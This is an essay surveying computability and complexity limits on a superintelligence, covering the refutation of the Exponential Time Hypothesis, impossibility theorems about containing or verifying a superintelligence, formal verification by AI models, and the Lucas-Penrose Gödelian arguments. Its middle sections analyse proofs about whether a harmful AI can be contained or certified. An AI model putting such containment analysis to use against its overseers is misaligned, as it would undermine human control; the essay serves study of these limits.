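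Aaronson makes a related point about knowledge. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. A program could find the next prime by testing each larger number in turn, and we can state beforehand a limit on how many steps it would need. Yet nobody would say that we knew the next prime. Aaronson's explanation is that we can efficiently write out the digits of 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1 but have no method proven to find the next prime efficiently. On this view, a reasoner doesn't know everything it could eventually derive.

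Complexity theory is a less secure basis for limits than computability theory, because most claims about hard problems rest on unproved assumptions, while Turing's theorem does not.

### Hard in the worst case

Both the time hierarchy theorem and the conjecture that P ≠ NP are about programs that must handle every input, including the hardest. Real problems are often much easier. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that programs now solve or closely approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems, such as planning a salesman's route, and that NP-completeness has become a reason to try another approach rather than to give up. Computational Complexity's *Does Programming Help You Understand Complexity?* (2026) advises a student that people now have to go looking for hard problems to find any.

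Random logical formulas show how uneven the difficulty can be. Suppose each formula is made of many small conditions, each involving three variables. A formula with few conditions per variable almost always has some combination of true and false values that satisfies all of them, while one with many almost never does. The formulas that seem hardest are near the transition, at about 4.27 conditions per variable.

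Chess is an even clearer example. The theorem about n-by-n boards has no consequences for the ordinary board, which has finitely many positions, so a table of perfect moves exists in principle. Nobody has that table or knows whether perfect play leads to a draw. Yet programs play far better than any human by looking a limited number of moves ahead and estimating which side is better placed. For most purposes, a superintelligent reasoner would also need only better answers than ours, not the best possible ones.

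This reply has limits, because people who design codes pick hard cases on purpose. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but the fastest known method for an ordinary computer to recover them from an n-digit product takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps. The security of such codes depends on typical cases being hard, which would not follow even from a proof that P ≠ NP.

A program also cannot always fall back on approximate answers. OpenAI's model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of simple equations. Even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies 1% is at least as hard as every problem in NP. This result again concerns the worst case, but it means that if P ≠ NP, then for some problems no efficient program reliably finds even a poor solution.

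A few theorems set limits for inputs of a specific size. In 1974 Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer proved that a circuit needs at least 10¹²⁵ gates to correctly judge every statement of up to 610 symbols in one simple logical language. Such a circuit would not fit in the observable universe even if each gate were the size of a proton, and a smaller circuit that reused its gates would need correspondingly more time. A reasoner might still correctly judge most of the statements anyone cared to ask about.

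### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, theorists' favourite assumption about how hard NP-complete problems are was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether some combination of true and false satisfies a formula made of three-variable conditions like those above. The hypothesis was that every program for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and c is some fixed number greater than zero. A strong version added that as the conditions get longer, no method stays much better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations.

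On 26 October OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes both versions. Anthropic also had one. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found its core on 16 October without human input. The expression 2^o(n) means 2 raised to a power, such as √n, whose ratio to n shrinks towards zero as n grows. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). That running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so P versus NP remains open.

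The exponent shrinks relative to n, but extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a million variables is about 0.97n. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in an online list of open problems, gave the record in August 2026 as about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2 to the power of 0.39n. On these figures, the new formula gives fewer steps only above roughly 2⁵⁶⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. The real threshold is far higher. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the paper's own settings that the algorithm tries every combination on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and conditions. Fortnow expects that no version will ever beat the methods practical solvers already use.

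The refutation therefore removed a supposed limit without making any real formula easier to solve. It also produced no new result for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Theorists can no longer use the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, although those conclusions may still be true.

### Assumed limits and proved ones

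In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of assumptions such as the strong hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture, but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them soon. A decade later, the strong hypothesis has been disproved and the Unique Games Conjecture has been proved.

Virginia Williams and Josh Alman disproved two other conjectures in October 2026, using an idea from an Anthropic model. One concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Theorists had believed that the exponent in n² could not be improved, but the new method takes about n^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers, that saves about 1%, even ignoring all other overhead. Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes notes from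 two years earlier on why people believed these conjectures. The main reasons were many people's failure to find a faster method and Gasarch's own opinion. The case for P ≠ NP is somewhat better, since an efficient program for one NP-complete problem would give efficient programs for all the others.

AI also proved new limits. In October OpenAI lowered the exponent for multiplying n-by-n tables of numbers to 2.25. It then proved that arithmetic circuits cannot do better (Computational Complexity, *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, 2026). In November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. They showed that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomially many operations to compute the permanent, a particular function of an n-by-n table. But Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains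 that such circuits may be much weaker than ordinary programs, so the result does not settle P versus NP.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow believes P ≠ NP and does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". A reader objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months. Given how the forecasts of 2016 turned out, Fortnow's prediction about timing probably deserves less weight than his belief that P ≠ NP. Either answer might change little in practice, since P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

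The claim that a superintelligent reasoner could not solve NP-complete problems efficiently relies on a conjecture, as arguments citing the Exponential Time Hypothesis did until October. The conjecture has better support than that hypothesis had, but a discovery could still overturn it, unlike the theorem about chess on boards of every size.

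## Theorems about verifying, predicting and containing a superintelligence

Several papers use Turing's theorem about halting to argue that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligence. The best known is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). It models a superintelligence as a program R that takes the state of the world as input D and acts on the result. A function Harm(R, D) is supposed to return "true" if running R on D would harm humans, and "false" otherwise.

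To show that no program can compute Harm in every case, they describe a program called HaltHarm. Its input is the text of a Turing machine T together with an input I for T, and it has two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. If that run finishes, carry out HarmHumans, an explicit procedure that harms people and takes a finite time.

T runs in isolation, so the first step harms nobody. HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I. A program that computed Harm could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

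This proof is correct. It is the argument for Rice's theorem with harm in place of sorting, and it would work just as well if the second step printed "hello", so the theorem by itself has little to do with danger or intelligence.

### From the theorem to the title

Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that R and the world are arbitrarily complex. They argue that R must therefore be able to simulate every Turing machine, and that D must include every input such a machine could run on. R's programming language must also contain the operation HarmHumans. They conclude that a superintelligence is in effect a superset of all Turing machines, so nobody can compute whether it will do harm.

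I don't think this follows. Consider a program that simulates any Turing machine it receives, discards the result, and never calls HarmHumans. It satisfies the assumption, which only requires the operation to exist in the language. The paper assumes that an isolated simulation harms nobody, so this program is harmless on every input, which can be proved in two lines. Harm is undecidable for HaltHarm because whether it does harm depends on the simulation's outcome. The same might be true of a superintelligence that acted on the results of arbitrary programs, but the ability to simulate them is not enough to make harm undecidable.

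The definition of containment is also demanding, because a control strategy has to stop R when there is reason to predict harm and allow it to run in all other cases. The theorem does not rule out a checker that never clears a harmful program but sometimes answers "don't know", and so fails to clear some harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in the best case we must accept an arbitrarily small but positive error rate, but that is true only if failing to clear a harmless program counts as an error.

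They also claim that a solution must simulate R to predict what it will do. But we can often work out what a program will do from its text. For instance, we don't have to run a program without loops or jumps to know that it must stop.

They used busy beavers to argue that the problem is hard in practice. They noted that no one had been able to prove whether about 40 five-state machines halt, and reasoned that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, would be harder to judge. Since then, the collaboration that found BB(5) has determined whether every five-state machine halts. The number of states is also a poor guide to how hard a machine is to predict. A payroll system has far more states than the six-state Antihydra, but we can predict much more of what it will do.

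### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, start from a weaker requirement. Their AI system may answer "don't know" whenever it likes. They prove that it still cannot have all three of these properties:

- **Accurate:** whenever it gives an answer other than "don't know", the answer is correct.
- **Trusted:** some group of people assume that it is accurate.
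- **Human-level:** if a human has a provably correct solution to some instance of a task, the system has at least some chance of solving that instance too.

Their main task is to determine whether a program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. For a system A that always finishes, the simplest version of what they call the Gödel program works like this:

1. Run A on the Gödel program's own text.
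2. If A answers "well-behaved", go into an endless loop.
3. If A answers anything else, stop.

This is the earlier argument about a halting checker that may give no answer, with stopping and looping swapped. The program loops only if A answers "well-behaved", so an accurate A cannot give that answer. The program therefore always stops, which means "not well-behaved" would also be wrong, and A has to answer "don't know".

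Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can use that as a premise to prove that the program is well-behaved. A could go through the same proof, but announcing the conclusion would make it false. If we programmed A to assume its own accuracy and announce whatever followed, it would answer "well-behaved" and the program would loop, so the assumption would be false.

The full version also covers systems that flip coins or sometimes run forever. In this version, the Gödel program takes two inputs, a program P and a supposed record of A's run on P. If the record is genuine and ends with the verdict "well-behaved", the Gödel program runs P on the same two inputs and returns an altered version of P's output. Otherwise it stops at once. Checking a record always takes finite time, and if A is accurate, any P it has approved will also stop. But if A ever approved the Gödel program itself, somebody could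 supply the record of that run. The Gödel program would then call itself on the same inputs forever, so the verdict would be wrong.

A time limit does not remove the problem. For any number of steps T, there is a program that can be shown by a short proof not to halt within T steps, but A must answer "don't know" about it unless A runs for nearly T steps. The program asks A whether the program will halt within T steps, stops if A answers "no", and otherwise loops. If A quickly answered "no", the program would halt in time and A would be wrong. People who trust A can see immediately that the program won't halt within T steps, and their proof is no longer for T = 10³⁰ than for T = 1,000. Panigrahy and Sharan get a similar result for deciding whether a path connects two points in a finite network.

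They extend the argument to harm by designating certain program states as harmful in advance. We can write a program that runs A on the program's own text and enters a harmful state if A answers "harmless". If A is accurate, always finishes and enters no harmful state itself, then A has to abstain, even though its users can prove that the program is harmless. The theorem therefore shows that A fails to clear a harmless program, but does not imply that A will ever clear a harmful one.

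"Human-level" is a misleading name for the third property, because people would fail the same test. For example, an accountant who is never wrong about programs might be asked about a program that loops forever if she says it will stop, and otherwise stops. Colleagues who trust her know that it will stop, but she cannot say so without making it false, so she is not human-level by the definition. A second AI that trusted the first could also certify the first one's Gödel program, but the second AI would have a Gödel program of its own. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior.

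So the result is best read as a limit on what any accurate reasoner, including a superintelligent one, can announce about programs that depend on its announcements. It is less clear how often this would matter. Panigrahy and Sharan concede that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases, but add, somewhat speculatively, that such self-referential calls may not be implausible once systems have general-purpose capabilities.

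### Calibrated systems

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that are allowed to be wrong sometimes. They call a randomised system calibrated if, whenever it answers "halts" with some probability p above zero, the program's true probability of halting is within 0.25 of p, and likewise for "does not halt". They prove that for every calibrated system that always finishes, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains. The proof again uses a program that runs the system on its own code, and adds a statistical procedure to estimate whether the system gives a certain answer more often than some threshold.

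This is much stricter than the usual sense of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain, even if she is badly wrong about particular days. Panigrahy and Sharan's definition requires calibration on each program separately. A program without coin flips either halts or doesn't, so a calibrated system may give the wrong answer about it in at most a quarter of the system's runs. The theorem doesn't rule out an AI whose probabilities are right on average over the programs people actually write.

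### Choosing programs that come with proofs

The most common reply to all these arguments is that undecidability concerns arbitrary programs, while designers choose which programs to build. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge made this reply in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Similarly, we may be able to prove that a particular program is safe, and engineers can write it to make the proof easier. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs as subroutines.

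I find this a convincing reply to the claim of impossibility, but it goes too far in suggesting that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Antihydra turned up among all the machines with six states without anyone designing it to be difficult, although nobody has shown that it is unpredictable in principle. CSER also accepts that complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice.

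Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, give a formal version of the reply. They assume a judge J, a program that takes an AI's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. An AI is aligned if J accepts its output for every input. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. But if we start with a finite set of provably aligned models and combine them using only operations that provably preserve alignment, every finite combination is also aligned. This gives an infinite set of provably aligned AIs.

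Their simplest construction works for any model M that always halts. It runs M on the given input and returns M's output if J accepts it. Otherwise, it returns another output that J is known to accept for that input. The combined program is aligned by definition, and nobody has to analyse M.

This works only if J always finishes and correctly captures what people want, and if every input has an acceptable output that the program can produce. Melo and colleagues say that defining J is the main difficulty in practice. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. They point out that an agent made by running a language model in a loop may never halt, even if the model itself always does, and that the most autonomous agents write and run their own code. They therefore require the whole system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps.

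The paper's title is slightly too strong, because halting alone does not make alignment decidable. For any Turing machine T, one can write a program that, on input n, runs T for n steps, then prints something J rejects if T has halted by then and something J accepts if not. This program halts on every input, but it is aligned only if T runs forever. A program that could decide alignment for all such programs could therefore solve the halting problem. The inputs must also be limited in size, as in the paper's example of a neural network with L-bit inputs. One could then try all 2ᴸ inputs, although Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this may take far too long. Building from proved parts avoids both problems, because it doesn't require deciding whether an arbitrary program is aligned.

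Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that finiteness and halting help only with a single fixed system, because an AI that modifies itself could become any of infinitely many systems. The objection uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can decide for every formula of first-order logic whether it holds in all finite structures. For any Turing machine, we can write a formula that holds in some finite structure if and only if the machine halts, since a complete record of a halting run is such a structure. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can give lasting certification only to an AI whose behaviour has stopped changing.

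But this again assumes that the verifier must handle every possible case. A designer could instead allow only changes that come with a proof, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule out such proofs. Löb's theorem makes it harder to determine whether a machine could verify its own successor this way.

### Formal verification in practice

Alfonseca and colleagues rejected this reply. They wrote that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, was available only for highly restricted kinds of program, such as those used in train scheduling. It certainly took a great deal of work at the time. The best-known example is seL4, a kernel (the core part of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4 took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code.

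Formal verification now takes much less work. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). It started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many automatically generated inputs to see whether any causes a failure. Claude proved that 239 such test programs would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not have covered them all. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs, which run to about 180 million lines according to OpenNET's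 *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

The proofs apply to compiled programs in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a single thread and a fixed amount of memory. They don't establish that the libraries are free of other bugs, or safe when other programs use them in ways the tests do not cover. Claude found no proof for some of the targets, and it patched bugs it found along the way. A designer can likewise change a program until it has a proof. With limited inputs and memory, the question is also decidable in principle, so the obstacle was the amount of work rather than Rice's theorem.

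Other recent proofs concern more complicated properties. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents at Google DeepMind to verify the library behind the messaging app Signal. The proofs show, among other things, that the protocol authenticates the parties and can recover its security after a compromise. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. These depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of machine code, which people have to trust.

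Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof. That is mostly right, but checkers have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed that Lean had accepted a very short bogus proof of the theorem because of a bug. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the bug, which the developers have since fixed.

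### Stating what harm is

A proof needs an exact statement of what it is supposed to prove, a point Wayne (2026) makes about software in general in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, specifications and models are becoming the bottleneck. Their employer sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but the 123 libraries support it. The fuzz tests already defined what counted as a failure, and Claude only had to translate those definitions into formal ones.

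Harm is much harder to define than a crash. Suppose a program prints "take two tablets". This may be good advice for an adult and dangerous for a small child, even though the processor goes through the same states in both cases. A formal definition of harm would have to describe who is reading and what the tablets do, and a proof would be only as reliable as that description. We could prove that the software running a neural network never crashes and still know nothing about the advice the network gives.

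The impossibility theorems don't depend on a formal definition of harm. Alfonseca and colleagues write "if R(D) is harmful to humans" as a line of their algorithm, and Panigrahy and Sharan let someone else choose the harmful states. This is enough to prove that no general method exists, whatever harm turns out to mean. Anyone who wants to prove that a particular AI is harmless has to supply a definition. A superintelligent reasoner could perhaps write a better one than we can, but no formal proof could confirm that it matches what people mean by harm, because what people mean is not a formal statement.

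## Philosophical arguments about whether a mind can exceed every formal system

The theorems discussed so far apply to programs and formal systems. People who follow Gödel's proof can apparently see that a system's Gödel statement is true, even though the system cannot prove it. Some philosophers have concluded from this that the human mind is not a program. If they are right, the theorems would limit a superintelligence made of software but not us.

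### Gödel's disjunction

In his 1951 lecture to the American Mathematical Society, Gödel argued more cautiously that either the human mathematical mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are problems of arithmetic that it could never solve by any proof it could conceive, or both. *On the question of absolute undecidability*, a 2010 chapter, describes such problems as undecidable relative to any justified set of axioms and adds that Gödel's original theorems did not produce an example.

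Koellner (2018) sets out the reasoning in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Let K be everything an idealised human mind could prove, and assume K contains only truths. If a machine could produce exactly the statements in K, K would be the set of theorems of some formal system. That system would be sound and therefore consistent, but by Gödel's second theorem it could not prove its own consistency. The statement that it is consistent would be a truth of arithmetic that the idealised mind could neither prove nor refute.

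Gödel called the disjunction a "mathematically established fact" and thought that either half would count against materialism. He argued that if the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be just the brain, which looks like a finite machine. If some problems are absolutely unsolvable, then mathematics is not only our own creation, because a creator knows all the properties of what he creates. This last claim seems wrong, because a programmer can write Antihydra, a program of a few lines, without knowing whether it ever stops.

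Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable. According to the philosopher Wilfried Sieg, Gödel claimed as early as 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. He didn't think he could prove these beliefs, but he expected a proof once somebody resolved the paradoxes about concepts, such as truth, that can apply to themselves.

### Lucas's argument

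The Oxford philosopher John Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem was already enough. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

1. A machine has a definite number of parts and kinds of operation, so whatever it can produce as true corresponds to the theorems of some formal system.
2. If that system is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, the machine cannot produce the system's Gödel statement as true.
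3. A human can follow Gödel's proof and see that the statement is true.
4. The machine is therefore not an adequate model of the human mind.

Lucas compared this to a game in which the mechanist has to go first and name a machine. If the mechanist then adds the missing statement, or even a rule for adding such statements forever, the result is a new machine with its own Gödel statement.

Turing had already replied to this kind of argument in 1950. He argued that people make mistakes too, and that someone who finds one machine's error has not outdone all machines at once. Lucas answered that the issue was whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better, so even one trivial difference would be enough. This answer is fair only if the third step is correct.

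Hilary Putnam had objected to that step in 1960, after Ernest Nagel and James Newman used a similar argument. Gödel's proof shows only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel statement is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. To conclude that the statement is true, a human would have to know that the machine is consistent, which is unlikely if the machine is very complicated.

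Lucas thought it reasonable for people to assert their own consistency, because we don't assert just anything, as an inconsistent system would, and we withdraw one side of a contradiction when we find it. But resolving to correct errors doesn't tell someone that none are left. A program could also correct itself, as the logician Hartley Rogers had suggested, by adopting unproved statements provisionally and dropping them if they led to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine would still follow definite rules, so Gödel's theorem would apply. But the version he cites requires that a program can list the accepted statements, and there may be no program that lists the statements a revising machine will never withdraw. Savelyev's theorem does cover revising machines, but to use it against one, a human would have to know that the machine never settles on a falsehood.

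Koellner gives an example of how much Lucas expects people to know. If we add the Riemann hypothesis to Peano arithmetic as an axiom, the new system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. In 2018 nobody could tell whether it was consistent. We can now, but only because of Alpöge's proof, not by looking at the axioms. We still don't know whether Peano arithmetic is consistent with the claim that the program Antihydra runs forever. A mind that could tell whether any given system is consistent could also decide whether any program halts, so anyone who assumes that humans have this ability has already assumed that they surpass every program.

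Lucas's conclusion also leaves room for artificial minds. He allowed that a very complicated construction of valves and relays might one day answer its own Gödel question correctly. In that case, he said, it would not be a machine in the relevant sense, and its builders would have created a mind. His thesis therefore depends partly on how "machine" is defined, as he more or less acknowledged. This exception doesn't cover ordinary software, which remains equivalent to a Turing machine however complicated it gets.

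### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and extended it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds two arguments in the later book. The first begins with a claim Chalmers accepts, that no formal system we could know to be sound captures our mathematical reasoning. A sound system could still capture our reasoning if we could not know that it was sound. Penrose tries to rule this out in two ways.

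Suppose we knew that a formal system F captured our reasoning. Since we know that we are sound, we would know that F is sound. Chalmers replies that we have no reason to think we could discover by introspection which system we are. We might learn this from brain research, but that information would come from outside F. We can suppose without contradiction that F, too, could learn from outside that it is consistent.

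Alternatively, suppose someone showed us F. Penrose thinks we could see that its axioms are true and its rules valid, because our reasoning could hardly depend on rules we find dubious. But F might be a simulation of an entire brain. Any such program can be converted into axioms and rules, though the rules may be about as complicated as the brain itself. We might use them reliably without being able to recognise them as valid.

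In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) lists several technical errors in Penrose's mathematics. For example, Penrose wrongly says that a consistent system stays consistent when we add its Gödel statement as an axiom. If we add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic, the resulting system is consistent, by Gödel's second theorem. But if we then add the statement that this new system is consistent, it follows that Peano arithmetic is consistent too, which contradicts the false axiom. A reasoner that is consistent but unsound can thus become inconsistent by adopting a true statement about itself. Feferman did not think that such errors were enough to defeat Penrose's case. Like Penrose, he found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he said that Penrose's argument did not strengthen that view.

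Penrose's second argument doesn't require anyone to inspect F and find it sound. Moravec (1995), in *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains*, notes that the book presents Penrose's case as a dialogue between a human called Albert Imperator and an advanced robot. In Chalmers's reconstruction it goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose a mathematician knows that F captures her reasoning.
2. She knows that she is sound, so she knows that F is sound. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". That axiom is true, so F′ is sound too.
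3. She therefore knows that the Gödel statement of F′ is true.
4. F′ cannot prove that statement.
5. But she is now equivalent to F′, since she has the reasoning powers of F and knows that she is F.
6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her reasoning.

This would show only that she cannot *know* that F captures her reasoning. Chalmers points out that even this would be a strong result, since it would mean nobody could discover such a thing in a laboratory. He saw no quick refutation, but came to believe that the fault lay in the second step, the assumption that she knows for certain that she is sound.

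His reason, which he owes largely to Daryl McCullough, is that this assumption leads to a contradiction without any help from F. Suppose a reasoner satisfies the three conditions for Gödel's second theorem, with "believes" in place of "proves". She believes that she believes whatever she believes, for instance. Suppose also that she is certain she never believes a contradiction. With ordinary arithmetic she can construct a statement G that amounts to "I do not believe G". She can then reason as follows:

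1. If I believed G, I would also believe that I believe G. But I would believe what G says, which is that I don't.
2. I would then believe a contradiction. I never do, so I don't believe G.
3. That is exactly what G says, so G is true.

She now believes G, and by the first step she believes a contradiction.

This derivation does not require the reasoner to be a program. A mind that could do uncomputable things would reach the same contradiction if it met the conditions and was certain of its own consistency. So even if a superintelligence could surpass every formal system, it still could not be completely certain that it was consistent. It could be very confident of its consistency, as most mathematicians are of ZFC's.

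Later work on Penrose's second argument has mostly concerned the notion of truth. The argument seems to need a notion of truth that applies to statements about truth, which is the source of paradoxes such as "this statement is not true". *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* (2003) concludes that the premises are inconsistent if the notion of truth is unrestricted. The usual restrictions either make the reasoning invalid or need assumptions that a mechanist can reject. *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* proves that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) used a system called DTK, which restricts truth in a natural way. In DTK, Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of Gödel's disjunction can be proved or refuted. Gödel had hoped that a good theory of truth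 would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine, but none of the several such theories that now exist has done so.

### Knowing that one is a machine

Koellner's first paper takes the older arguments on their own terms and assumes an idealised mind with great powers. This mind knows every truth of pure logic and every logical consequence of what it knows. It knows only truths, and whenever it knows something, it knows that it knows it. No actual person comes close, since most truths of pure logic contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants all this for the sake of argument, because if we cannot prove that even such a mind surpasses every machine, we cannot prove it from weaker assumptions either.

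The formal language puts "it is known that" in front of a statement, just as it does with "not". Nobody can then write the statement "This statement is unknown", which avoids a contradiction like the one Chalmers derived. William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction in this setting. He and Timothy Carlson also worked out which claims about the mind are compatible with the principles.

| Claim about the idealised mind | Compatible with the principles? |
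|---|---|
| Some machine has the same mathematical output | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The mind knows that some machine has the same output | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows to have the same output | No (Reinhardt) |

The mind could therefore be a machine, and could even know this, but it could not know which machine it was. The two positive results show that nobody can use these principles to refute the claim that the mind is a machine, but they don't show that the claim is true. Koellner thinks it is hard to see what further assumption Lucas or the early Penrose relied on.

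Gödel seems to have anticipated most of this. He told the logician Hao Wang that if some theorem-proving machine were equivalent to human mathematical intuition, then either we would not know its exact specification or we would not know that it works correctly. The first is true of people, since nobody has a full specification of a brain. An AI might be able to read its own code, but then the second would have to be true, and it would lack mathematical certainty that its own reasoning is sound.

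### Reasoners that make mistakes

Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, objects that Gödel's argument doesn't apply to actual people, because it requires them to be infallible and to reason only by formal rules. In experiments on estimating magnitudes, a third of the participants gave answers wrong by roughly 30,000%. Even a small lapse would undermine the argument, because a single contradiction lets a formal system prove every statement.

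Charlesworth therefore proposes a theorem that tolerates mistakes. An agent here is anything that gives at most one answer to each numbered question, and may often be wrong. The questions concern halting, and for each program the agent has to choose between "halts" and "runs for ever". According to the theorem, at least one of two things is true of every agent:

- no software can reproduce its answers
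- there is a program for which it does not choose the right answer

If software reproduced the agent's answers and all of them were right, the software would solve the halting problem, which no software can do. The agent must choose between statements because an agent asked about one at a time could accept every true statement by accepting everything.

This theorem is valid, and it applies to people because its conclusion is so weak. An agent that always answers "halts" satisfies it by being wrong about every program that runs forever. People satisfy it too, since nobody lives long enough to answer more than finitely many questions. Gödel's second alternative was that some problem is beyond any proof a human mind could conceive, whereas here a different agent may easily answer the missed question. The more informative part of the theorem is that, given software that reproduces an agent's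 answers, one can compute a particular question that the agent gets wrong or leaves unanswered. Anyone with the code of a software superintelligence could therefore compute such a question for it.

### If the arguments worked, and if they fail

If Lucas is right, machines with all human cognitive abilities are impossible, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes. A software superintelligence would then lack an ability that every competent mathematician has. But Lucas conceded that machines might outdo people in nearly all respects and that the questions they cannot answer are rather trivial. A machine could meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence without ever recognising that its own Gödel statement is true. If human thought uses an uncomputable physical process, as Penrose's version holds, engineers could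 perhaps avoid this limit by building that process into an AI.

These arguments probably fail, however. If they do, Gödel's theorem gives us no reason to think that people can do mathematics that no program can, and a superintelligence would not be exempt just because it is much cleverer than people. If people and a superintelligence are both equivalent to programs, each has its own Gödel statements, which may differ.

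A machine might surpass even the idealised human mind, as Corradini and Galvan (2024) point out in *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System*. They argue that if a machine proves a statement of arithmetic that humans could never know, then humans cannot know that the machine is consistent.

The proof is not quite right as stated, because it wrongly assumes that a consistent system proves only true statements of arithmetic. Feferman's example is a counterexample. Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is consistent, and we can know that it is, yet it proves something that nobody could know, since it is false. The argument works if we replace "consistent" with "sound". Humans could check that the machine had proved the statement, so if they also knew the machine was sound, they would know the statement was true.

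If a superintelligence ever went beyond what humans could prove even in principle, humans could not be mathematically certain that it was sound, though they might still trust it because of its track record. An idealised human with unlimited time could have found every one of the AI proofs of 2026, so those proofs do not go beyond what humans could prove in principle.

### Computing power and quality of thought

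In 2012 the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann used computability to argue against superintelligence. He modelled minds as evolving, non-uniform computational systems that interact with their surroundings. A non-uniform system may use a different program for each input length. No single program has to generate the whole series of programs, so the series can contain uncomputable information. For example, the program for each length could include a table of the correct answers to all halting questions of that length.

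Such systems form an infinite hierarchy, and Wiedermann placed human-level intelligence no higher than a class called Σ₂. A typical question in this class is whether a given program runs for ever on at least one input. Even with an oracle for the halting problem, no program could decide all such questions. Wiedermann called a system superintelligent only if it surpasses the human level. Some problems in Σ₂ grow in difficulty faster than any computable function, so he concluded that even exponential growth in computing power would never lead to superintelligence.

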